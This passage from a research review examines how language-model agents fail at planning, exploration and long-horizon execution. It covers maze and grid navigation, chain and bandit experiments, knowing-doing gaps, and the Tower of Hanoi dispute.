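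Leaving out a door matters less to an agent that sees the result of each move, since it can open the door when it gets there. OmniBot does this when it can add subgoals, so the comprehension rate roughly indicates how well an outline would work for an agent with competent low-level skills. An outline can still fail if the door is locked and the key is several rooms back.

### From whole plans to single moves

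Malek and colleagues conclude that the strongest models fail mainly at plan synthesis, because these models can simulate well enough to check a plan. Their tests don't quite establish this, because Predict and Plan use different levels, with at most 20 objects in Predict and up to 180 in Plan. Also, if a sequence of moves never runs into anything, a model can find the final position by counting steps and turns without consulting the map.

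The failed plans, by contrast, usually included a move into an occupied cell, as 95% of Claude Opus 4.6's did on the largest grids. A model could therefore do well on Predict and still miss the kind of mistake that ruins its plans. Yang and colleagues' text games have a similar limitation, because models only had to simulate correct solutions. A more direct test would have a model predict where its own failed plans lead.

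An agent that chooses one move at a time can learn about an obstacle by bumping into it, although it still has to find a way round. Kimi-K2.5 had no such feedback when it wrote one failed plan of 23 actions. The thirteenth action ran into a grey ball whose position was in the prompt, and the plan then repeated the same move eight more times. The agent ended eight cells from the target.

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) measures how much this feedback helps. Three models attempted the same 15 mazes in several ways, making 45 attempts each way. They succeeded in 27 attempts when they chose one action per turn, 20 when they planned several steps per turn, and 11 when they wrote the whole plan at once. Even when choosing one action per turn, they failed 18 times. The prompts didn't explain what the objects in the maze do,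 so feedback probably helped more than it would on LLM-BabyBench.

The planning horizons also depend on how much the models reason. Malek and colleagues left every model at its default setting. GPT-5.4 does no hidden reasoning by default, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, while Kimi-K2.5 appeared to reason for four to six minutes per answer. This may explain why GPT-5.4's horizon was 9 actions and Kimi-K2.5's was 30 as much as any difference in ability does.

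More reasoning can greatly improve open-loop planning. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) showed models pictures of mazes and asked them to give the complete shortest path or say that no path exists. With no hidden reasoning, GPT-5.4 solved 12 of 100 mazes, eight of which were empty or nearly empty grids. It solved 85 with low reasoning effort and 91 with medium. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often misread the pictures, but it solved 80 of the 100 with low effort when it received the mazes as text.

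Reasoning extended the horizon but did not remove the limit on it. GPT-5.5, which solved 96 of those 100 mazes at medium effort, solved only four of ten harder mazes on 20 by 20 grids. These four included all three mazes that had no path, but only one of the seven that did, whose shortest routes were 28 to 42 moves. Two of its answers reached the 8,192-token limit, so a larger allowance might have helped. A closed-loop agent is less affected by the limit on the horizon because it can reason again before each move.

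Extra attempts help some models much more than others. Kimi-K2.5's success rate on Plan rose from 75% with one attempt to 95% when at least one of three attempts had to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 75% chance of success on every grid, the three-attempt rate would be 98%. Most of its failures were therefore on grids it could solve on another try. Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 77% to 86%, so it tended to fail repeatedly on the same grids.

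Having three plans helps only if someone can tell which one works. A model that could reliably simulate its own plans could test several in writing and submit a good one, so the 20-point gap suggests that Kimi-K2.5 doesn't do this reliably. Missing replies also account for some of the gap. On the largest grids, 28 of the model's 240 attempts returned no reply, and these made up about 30% of its failures there. A closed-loop agent gets something like extra attempts within a single run if it can undo its mistakes and has enough steps left.

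### Choosing moves on a partly hidden map

Feedback doesn't help an agent that keeps repeating the same moves. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) tested nine models in a closed loop on 19 by 21 grids. The agent sees a 5 by 5 window around itself, and cells it has seen stay on the map. At each step, the model receives the current map and the previous position and action, and replies with up, down, left or right.

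The easy layout has a single barrier, the medium one has an S-shaped channel with dead-end bays, and the hard one is a maze. In the navigation task, the agent has 400 steps to reach a goal shown on the map. In the exploration task, it has to reveal as much of the grid as possible. The table gives the zero-shot results, with the average number of steps in successful navigation runs in brackets.

| Model | Trained to reason | Easy (shortest path 26) | Medium (25) | Hard (24) | Map revealed: easy, medium, hard |
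|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | yes | 100% (26) | 100% (48) | 100% (32) | 100%, 100%, 89% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | yes | 100% (29) | 100% (52) | 100% (43) | 100%, 99%, 59% |
| GPT-5-mini | yes | 100% (60) | 0% | 100% (56) | 99%, 99%, 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | no | 100% (106) | 0% | 0% | 40%, 17%, 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 100% (60) | 0% | 0% | 35%, 16%, 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 30% (189) | 0% | 30% (207) | 44%, 42%, 43% |
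| Mistral-Large (123B) | no | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30%, 29%, 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | optional mode | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53%, 23%, 29% |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 43%, 23%, 26% |
| Random moves | | 8% (282) | 3% (316) | 8% (283) | 54%, 46%, 36% |

On all three layouts, five of the nine models revealed less of the map than random moves did. The weaker models tended to move up and right, most clearly in the exploration task, where they had no goal to move toward. On the easy layout, this often trapped them in the top right corner, where they could repeat the same moves for more than 100 steps.

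The prompt may have made these loops harder to escape. The map shows which cells the agent has seen, but not which it has visited. Once the agent stops revealing new cells, it gets almost the same prompt each time it returns to the same place, so little in the prompt would lead it to choose differently. Sandfuchs and colleagues kept the history short because they found that longer histories caused confusion and looping. They didn't report a test with a short list of visited cells, which would have addressed the problem more directly.

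The study concludes that a model's training and its reasoning during the test predict success better than its size does. Size was a poor predictor. Without worked examples, GPT-OSS-120B always reached the goal, while Mistral-Large, with about as many parameters, never did, and DeepSeek-R1, with 685 billion, usually failed. Training a model to reason was not enough, since QwQ-32B also never reached the goal without examples. Five worked examples raised QwQ-32B's success to between 8% and 31%, depending on the layout, and Mistral-Large's to at most 23%. The three best models all come from OpenAI, and the researchers acknowledge that these models may have seen related tasks in training.

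GPT-5-mini's results are also hard to explain by reasoning or size. It solved the easy and hard layouts in every run but never solved the medium one, even with five worked examples. With only three layouts, a model's score can depend heavily on whether its tendencies suit one of them. GPT-5 reached the goal in every run, but on the medium layout it took nearly twice as many steps as the shortest path. Some extra steps are unavoidable when the map is hidden, but it is unclear how many because the study didn't include a conventional search program for comparison.

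### Loops in stronger models

By November 2026, the strongest models could complete much longer routes in a closed loop. The main test in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* has 50 mazes, which the models saw only as pictures. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, including several that needed 77 to 89 actions. The length of the shortest solution explained about 2% of the variation in GPT-6 Astra's progress and less than 1% in Claude Opus 5.5's, compared with 21% for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

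Length mattered so little partly because these models solved none of the 35 mazes in which a switch opens a gate, a rule the prompt didn't explain. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the 15 mazes without a switch. The picture-only format also made the test harder. In the preliminary test with three other models, removing the text description of the current state cut successful attempts from 27 to 5 out of 45.

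The two models got stuck in different ways. In GPT-6 Astra's failed runs, the last 30 steps typically covered seven cells, all already visited. Claude Opus 5.5 repeated actions that did nothing. It tried 570 times to pick up a key from an adjacent cell, which works in standard MiniGrid, but in these mazes the agent has to stand on the key. It stood on a key and picked it up only seven times. Its world model was wrong, and it didn't correct it despite repeated evidence in the pictures.

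Written notes may help an agent keep track of where it has been. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) tested agents that had to find a key, a treasure chest and an exit without seeing a map. On mazes of 5 by 4 cells with rivers and pits that move the agent, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time from the raw history and 60% when it first wrote notes on what it had explored. Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate rose from 40% to 70%. These figures come from only a few runs, and writing notes also let the models reason more. Smaller models failed every time on these mazes, even with notes.

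Models can also loop when they have the information they need. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on 5 by 5 grids where the agent sees only the four neighbouring cells but keeps a record of what it has seen. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in 13% of runs and went back and forth in 81%. GPT-OSS-20B reached it in 55% and looped in 33%, while Qwen2.5-32B reached it in 58% and looped in 42%.

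The researchers then trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activations, to estimate how far each move would leave the agent from the goal. In 34% to 58% of the situations tested, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. In less than 2%, the model chose the best move and the probe did not identify it.

Luo and colleagues trained the probe on correct answers for 1,200 maps, so it may have worked out part of the answer itself from map information that the model had not used to rank the moves. They therefore also changed the model's activations during a run, using the probe to decide which action to favour. This improved results on the grid and in WebShop, where Qwen2.5-32B's average score rose from 0.36 to 0.45 out of 1. The gains support their view that the model makes some bad moves because it fails to use information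 it already has, although most of the shortfall in WebShop remained.

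## Chain and bandit experiments on exploration and delayed reward

A grid agent that goes in circles may have misread the map, lost track of where it has been or given up its search too early. A chain of states rules out the first cause because it has no map, and the agent can only go left or right. There is a small reward near the start and a much larger one at the far end. According to *EUBRL* (2025), researchers have used chains to test exploration since 2000.

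### A six-state chain

```
State                  1      2    3    4    5    6
Reward for "left"    0.005    0    0    0    0    0
Reward for "right"     0      0    0    0    0    1
```

In this simplified version, the agent starts in state 1 and has 20 steps. Going left from state 1 or right from state 6 leaves it where it is. An agent that always goes left earns 20 × 0.005 = 0.1. An agent that always goes right earns nothing for five steps and then 1 on each of the remaining 15, for a total of 15.

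The chain tests different abilities depending on whether the prompt lists the rewards. If it does, the agent only has to compare 0.1 with 15, but an agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward will never leave state 1, as in the proofs about greedy choice. If the prompt leaves the rewards out, the agent also has to explore, and its early experience is misleading because its first move left gives a small reward while its first five moves right give none.

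An agent that moves at random has a (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 chance of going straight to state 6, at the far end. Counting indirect routes, it reaches state 6 in 45% of 20-step runs. But an agent that has come to prefer left and tries right only one time in ten has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going straight there.

### RiverSwim

RiverSwim, the standard version of this test, adds a current. Swimming left always works. Swimming right moves the agent right 35% of the time and left 5% of the time, and otherwise leaves it in place. The table gives the average number of steps to reach state 6, assuming the chance of moving right from state 1 is also 35%.

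| | Always right | Left or right at random |
|---|---|---|
| Chain without a current | 5 | 30 |
| RiverSwim | 16 | about 1,000 |

With the current, each extra state roughly triples the time a random agent needs, but adds only about three steps for an agent that always swims right. To explore the river, an agent must therefore keep swimming in a direction that has given no reward so far.

*Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) describes DeepSea, a related deterministic test. Each step also takes the agent down one row of a grid, and the run ends at the bottom. The prize is in the far corner, so a single wrong move puts it out of reach. On a grid with 20 rows, an agent moving at random finds the prize about once in a million runs.

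### Posterior sampling with prompted parts

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, used a shortened river to test a remedy. Instead of leaving a language model to explore in its own way, they had it carry out posterior sampling, an existing algorithm that provably explores well in many small environments. The agent plays a series of short episodes:

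1. The researchers describe in words what the agent knows about the river and how unsure it is.
2. Before each episode, one language model reads this description and writes a single hypothesis about the whole river, including where each move leads and what it pays.
3. A second model chooses the actions in that episode as if the hypothesis were true.
4. After the episode, a third model reads what happened and updates the description.

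The algorithm explores because the agent acts on one hypothesis for a whole episode. Until the agent has seen the far end, some hypotheses will include a large reward there. When it acts on one of these, it keeps swimming right instead of drifting back after a stroke or two.

To save money, the researchers cut the river to three states and each episode to six steps. Always swimming left then earns 0.03 per episode. An agent that always swims right reaches the far end in time to collect a reward of 1 in about 55% of episodes (on the same assumption as above) and earns nothing in the rest, so swimming right is still far better on average.

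The experiment measured regret, the total reward an agent loses over all episodes by not following the best policy. If regret keeps growing in a straight line, the agent isn't learning. With GPT-4o doing all three jobs, regret grew almost in a straight line. The model choosing the actions sometimes mixed up the probabilities in the hypothesis or failed to plan ahead. In rare cases, the model updating the description dropped a move, which could stop the agent from learning the way to the far end. With o1-mini, an early reasoning model, regret levelled off about as well as it does for the ordinary algorithm without language models.

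The change of model may not account for all of this improvement, because the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also changed. GPT-4o wrote its hypotheses at a temperature of 0.5, and o1-mini at 1. In a separate test with five slot machines, GPT-4o often explored too little at temperatures up to 1 and did well at 1.2. At low temperatures, it tended to write down the likeliest hypothesis instead of drawing one at random. Similarly, GPT-4's simulated coin flips produced the likelier outcome too often.

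A better model did not help agents that lacked the algorithm. ICRL, which puts past episodes in the prompt and has the model choose actions, found the best policy in just over a quarter of trials and settled for the small reward in 60%. Reflexion, which has the model write advice to itself after each episode, stopped trying to reach the far end after failed attempts. Switching to o1-mini made little difference to Reflexion and made ICRL worse.

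### One more state

Adding a fourth state, with episodes of 20 steps, made the o1-mini version fail, and its regret again grew linearly. This was partly because its hypotheses kept including nonexistent moves with invented rewards, even though the agent had counted its past moves correctly.

But many episodes failed even when the hypothesis was accurate. The model choosing the actions did not infer that crossing the whole river was worth far more than repeatedly collecting the small reward, even when prompted to reason step by step. Always going left earns 0.1 in 20 steps, while an agent that always swims right reaches the large reward at the far end after about nine steps on average. Since the hypothesis already included the large reward, these episodes show a failure to plan for a delayed reward rather than a failure to explore.

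Arumugam and Griffiths suspect that the longer description of the river distracted o1-mini, and they expected stronger models to handle it. o1-mini dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about models from 2026.

GPT-4o did much better when feedback was immediate. In Wordle and a combination lock with 720 possible codes, the agent learns after each letter or digit whether it was right. In both games, posterior sampling with GPT-4o explored more effectively than the other designs. Even with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the best of the other designs was not significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o.

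### Bandits, the one-state case

A bandit is a decision process with only one state. The agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions and receives a reward that usually depends partly on chance. Its choices don't change what it can do later, so it doesn't need to plan. It only has to decide how often to try other actions before settling on the one that seems best.

*Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) distinguishes the difficulty of visiting every state from the difficulty of finding a good policy from the data gathered there. A bandit involves only the difficulty of judging actions from limited data, while RiverSwim also makes the states that matter hard to reach. Neither has walls, objects or actions with preconditions, so a model could do well on both and still fail the key-and-door task. The best plan on a chain is also to repeat one action, so a model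 that tends to go right could solve it without exploring or planning.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested older models on a bandit with five buttons. One button paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. In more than 60% of 500-step runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early on and never returned to it. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of how often each button had been tried and its average payout. Without the summary, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of 12% of 200-step runs, compared with 3% when it had the summary.

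### Greedy and repetitive choices in Gemma 2

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examines the causes of such failures in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model pressed coloured buttons for 50 steps in each of 64 bandits. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger ones 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%.

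The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten steps and kept pressing whichever had given the best rewards so far. Schmied and colleagues call this greediness, and they compared the models with UCB, a standard algorithm that scores each action by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger the less often it has been tried. An untried action has an infinite score, so UCB tries every action once before it repeats any.

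Trying only some of the buttons can work better than trying them all. With 20 buttons and 50 steps, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB, which uses its first 20 steps to try every button. The researchers attribute this to the short runs. How much the models explored also depended on the wording. When the options had numbers instead of colours, the largest model tried almost 90% of them when there were ten and 60% when there were 20.

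The smallest model had a different problem, frequency bias: it repeated whatever action appeared most often in the prompt. To measure this, the researchers made up short histories of random choices and then repeated the last choice up to 100 times. With many repetitions, the 2-billion-parameter model picked the most frequent action 96% of the time, even though another action in the history had earned a higher reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time and was greedy instead.

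Frequency bias could explain some of the loops that small models get into on grids, because each repeated move adds another example to the history for the model to copy. This explanation is less likely for larger models.

### Calculating the right action and taking another

The researchers also measured the knowing-doing gap by instructing the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate a score for every button and press the button with the highest score. They ran this test for 50 steps in each of 64 bandits.

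The "knowing" score compared the model's reasoning with the true UCB scores, recalculated from the same history. The reasoning counted as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even if the numbers were slightly off. For the "doing" score, a choice was classed as optimal if the button had the highest UCB score of all, greedy if it had the highest score among those already tried but not the highest of all, and "other" in all remaining cases.

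The model's reasoning was correct in 87% of steps (89% in an appendix), but the model usually pressed the greedy button anyway. In the paper's introduction, the figure is 64% of the steps with correct reasoning, while the main text gives 58% greedy and 21% optimal, possibly because the 58% is a share of all steps, in which case it would be 67% of the steps with correct reasoning. By the main text's figures, the model chose the greedy button nearly three times as often as the optimal one.

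Under these definitions, a greedy choice can differ from the optimal one only if the model has never tried the optimal button. For example, a model that has tried nine of ten buttons might correctly calculate that the tenth has the highest score, then press the best of the other nine. The gap therefore shows that the model avoids untried buttons, rather than that it is generally unable to act on its own conclusions. The percentages also count steps, so a model that ignores the same button for 40 steps adds 40 greedy choices to the total.

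When the models had to try every button once at the start, the 27-billion-parameter model did almost as well as UCB. It could choose well among the buttons once it had information about all of them.

These rates also don't measure how much reward agents lose because of the gap. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark of long decision tasks, criticises earlier evidence for this omission. It compares each agent with a reference policy that has exactly the same information, to separate the reward lost by misjudging the situation from the reward lost by acting badly on a correct judgement.

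*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) describes a similar gap in small models that answer questions about scientific papers. Such a model may correctly conclude that the answer is probably in a different section and still repeat the same search. Training models to draft a plan before acting made them more efficient without reducing their accuracy.

### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller Gemma models with reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning. The models received the bandit's reward for each choice and a penalty for replies without a valid action. Regret fell for both models. Training also raised the share of the ten buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried by 12 percentage points, although that share fell at first.

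Training also weakened frequency bias. When the history contained at most ten repetitions, the smallest model picked the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%, but the bias remained strong after many repetitions.

Adding a bonus reward for each untried button worked better, raising the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Models trained to imitate UCB from 32,000 recorded runs did about as well as UCB. Even a small model can therefore learn to explore well, though it didn't learn to during its original training.

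The researchers also used tic-tac-toe, where each move affects later ones. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against a random opponent, training raised the smallest model's average score from 0.15 to 0.75. When the prompt no longer listed the legal moves, the trained model scored only 0.45.

According to the abstract, training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. But the paper reports the UCB test only for the 27-billion-parameter model before this training, so the claim is based on better choices overall, not on a repeat of the test.

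### Tests with 2026 models

Newer models explore simple bandits much better, at least when the prompt doesn't suggest the wrong action. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models three actions each and changed only the names of the actions. Some names were random strings such as "f4tjo5". Others ranked the actions from "Highest" to "Lowest", or hinted at the ranking through general knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" in a farming task. The misleading versions swapped the names of the best and worst actions.

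The table shows regret in a task where the model recommends clothes. Always choosing the best action gives 0, always choosing the worst gives 1, and choosing at random gives about 0.5.

| Agent | Random names | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks | Swapped general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
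| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random names, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB. With misleading names, Qwen and OLMo did much worse than choosing at random, because they kept picking the action with the most promising name and hardly tried the others. Starting with an action called "Highest" is reasonable, but trying each action once would have exposed the mistake, because rewards in this test didn't vary by chance.

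This bandit was easier than Krishnamurthy and colleagues' five-button one, so the good results with random names don't prove that greediness is gone. The study also did not measure frequency bias.

The models explored much more when rewards were negative than when they were positive. Austin and colleagues suggest that models evaluate a reward relative to the rewards they expect. If so, the small positive reward at the start of a chain could be enough to stop a model from exploring further.

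Written reasoning seems to reduce the knowing-doing gap in single decisions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked models for the probability of an event and, separately, for a decision that depended on it. They then divided the cost of bad decisions into two parts:

total loss = loss from a wrong belief + loss from not acting on the belief

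Suppose a doctor should treat a patient if the chance of disease is above 30%. The true chance is 50%, and the model estimates 40%. Its estimate is too low but still above the threshold for treatment. If the model decides against treatment, the whole loss comes from not acting on its belief.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 lost a lot in this way even on the simplest problems. With medium reasoning, it made no mistakes on them that led to losses. When given the probability directly, GPT-5.5 chose the matching action 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning, and reliably with reasoning. On harder problems, the models that reasoned well lost mainly because their estimates were wrong.

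Reasoning also helped models decide when to use a software tool. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares how often a model correctly judges that it needs a tool but fails to call one with how often the reverse happens. The difference was about 43 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 2 points for the version that reasons first.

Results from longer tasks are less encouraging. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that the knowing-doing gap was the largest source of error for every strong system it tested, including a reasoning model. Some systems read facts correctly but failed to combine them, some reacted to irrelevant details, and some chose the wrong subgoal. This definition of the gap is broader than the one in the UCB test, and choosing the wrong subgoal could equally count as a planning failure.

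In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models in text gridworlds often represented the state and the value of actions internally more reliably than their behaviour suggested. Luo and colleagues similarly found that a probe could often identify a better move than the one the model made.

An agent can also explore enough and then ignore what it finds. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted solutions in three benchmarks of programming and everyday computer tasks. Agents regularly came across the solutions but rarely used them. The study attributes this to a lack of curiosity, although an agent might also avoid a planted solution because using it looks like cheating.

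## Experiments in which the plan is supplied

Researchers can separate bad planning from unreliable execution by giving the model the plan and every fact it needs. If the model still fails, the cause is not bad planning or missing knowledge. On the key-and-door grid, this would mean giving the model the nine actions and asking it to send them one at a time.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which the plan is a list of words. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. The model receives one word per turn, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total.

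| Turn | Word | Value | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 |

The prompt also contains worked examples, so this is a few-shot test. The researchers ran it on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and did not let them write any reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Formatting errors explain little of this, except in Qwen3-8B, which often wrote out the whole sum where the prompt allowed only the answer.

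Larger models lasted for more turns, although the task requires no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

Models almost never failed when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two. When they kept a running total of numbers supplied in the prompt, their accuracy declined slowly, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty therefore seems to come from keeping track of something that changes while doing another task. An agent on the key-and-door grid has a similar problem if it must remember whether it holds the key while it works out which way to turn.

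### Long contexts and earlier mistakes

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on. A longer context could cause this by itself. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work in which accuracy fell with length even when the extra text was blank space. But the context of a longer run also contains more of the model's own mistakes, which might lead it to make more. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

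To tell the two apart, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past replies so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, any drop since turn 1 must come from length. Length can't explain a further drop when the history contains more errors, because the history is just as long. Inherited errors don't count against the model, so if the history gave 3 at turn 3 in the example above, −29 would be a correct reply at turn 4.

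Both effects appeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even with a correct history, and it fell further as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. Larger size helped only with the first effect. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still got worse after a flawed one. By contrast, the frequency bias that Schmied and colleagues measured in Gemma 2 was much weaker in the largest model.

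The researchers suggest that a history full of wrong totals acts as a set of bad examples, because language models learn to continue the patterns in their input. The inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes a model would make on its own, however, so the experiment shows that errors in the history can do harm, but less clearly how much they do in an ordinary run.

Several remedies had quite different results:

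| Change | Effect on self-conditioning |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on | Gone, even when every earlier reply was wrong |
| Gemma 3 models with a prompt to reason step by step | Still present |
| A prompt to recheck the previous total | Helped Gemma 3 early on, then filled up its context |
| Showing only the most recent turns | Much weaker |

The Qwen3 models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards doing the task correctly, not just continuing the text plausibly. But the harness also deleted their reasoning after each turn, while the Gemma 3 models could see all of their earlier reasoning, so either difference could explain the result. The Qwen3 models' reasoning never referred back to their earlier answers, so a wrong answer had little chance of causing later errors.

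Showing only recent turns works here because the latest total is the only past information the task requires. If an agent exploring a partly hidden grid saw only recent turns, it would lose its record of where it had already looked.

### How far reasoning models get

Sinha and colleagues also tested how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Models managed about six when they answered immediately and far more when they reasoned first. In 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and never corrected, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,800 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's about one in 1,900.

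The researchers repeated the test with products of 2 by 2 matrices, which are harder than sums to compute in parallel. Models that answered immediately couldn't multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again helped a great deal.

More recent work tests longer chains of dependent actions. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that converts text into a fixed-length code. The instructions set out the procedure, and software tools did the arithmetic. The model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and copy four large numbers from one call to the next, where a single wrong digit would make the result incorrect.

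With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct, a 62% success rate that corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. The published rate excludes another 71 runs with the same provider that produced no answer. Some were abandoned development runs, while others looped or stopped early. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 20% and the per-call accuracy to 99.2%.

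The errors were also unevenly spread. Seven of the longer runs skipped the same eight rounds of the procedure, jumping from round 39 to round 48, and none of them succeeded.

Pai and Xian found that success collapsed when the harness removed the model's earlier reasoning. This looks like the opposite of the running-sum result, where models did well without it. The difference may arise because each visible reply in the running-sum task contains everything the model needs, whereas in the MD5 task the model also has to keep its place in a long procedure. Putting the same reasoning into the model's visible replies didn't help, so the effect may depend on how this model learned to use its reasoning.

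Accuracy also falls with length in other tests that supply the procedure. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), average accuracy on arithmetic procedures was about 43 percentage points lower with 95 steps than with 5, and models rarely corrected a wrong answer within the same reply. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) gave models the rule table of a finite-state machine and a list of inputs. Larger models did better on short runs but remained unreliable on long ones. Even with a complete plan, a model must find the rule that applies, and many errors came from picking the wrong one when each state had many rules.

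### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about execution concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player has to move all the others out of the way, and afterwards move them all back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.

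In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 for complete solutions to the Tower of Hanoi. The models did well with a few disks but almost always failed with about eight or more. They also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became too hard, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the models had hit a limit in their ability to reason.

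Critics replied that the test itself caused much of the failure. The table shows how long the answers have to be, using the estimate of 10 tokens per move in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), and the chance of a flawless solution at two constant levels of accuracy.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Flawless at 99% per move | Flawless at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
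| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 | 0.03% |

The models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimate 8 tokens per move. At that rate, the limit allows a full answer for about 13 disks, or somewhat fewer because reasoning also uses tokens. The limit makes a full answer impossible for the largest puzzles, but it can't explain failure at eight disks. In a revised comment, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues instead that models choose to cut long answers short. In one replication, a model stopped partway and wrote that it wanted to avoid making the answer too long.

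This may explain some failures, but not wrong moves. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first error around move 100, roughly a thousand tokens into its answer.

Another complaint is that the models weren't allowed to use tools. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran only a few trials. Khan and colleagues tested tools on another of the puzzles, River Crossing. Without tools, o4-mini labeled some solvable versions impossible, but with them it solved much larger versions. An agent in practice could normally write a program, so the ban understates what it can achieve. But a correct program doesn't show that the model could carry out the moves itself, which is the ability being tested when the prompt contains the algorithm.

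I think the strongest objection is the arithmetic in the last two columns.

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse on a graph of success against the number of disks. A model that gets 99% of moves right would usually solve five disks and almost never solve nine, even if it had not reached a limit on its reasoning.

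However, a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error earlier with twelve disks (before move 50) than with ten. At a constant rate, the first error would come at about the same move on average in both cases.

River Crossing had a worse flaw, because Shojaee and colleagues counted models as failing when the puzzle had no solution, as is the case with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves, yet struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty, because the smaller puzzle leaves far less room for error.

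### Playing the puzzle move by move

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle and asked for only the next few moves in each prompt. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, which suggests that long answers are not the main problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress.

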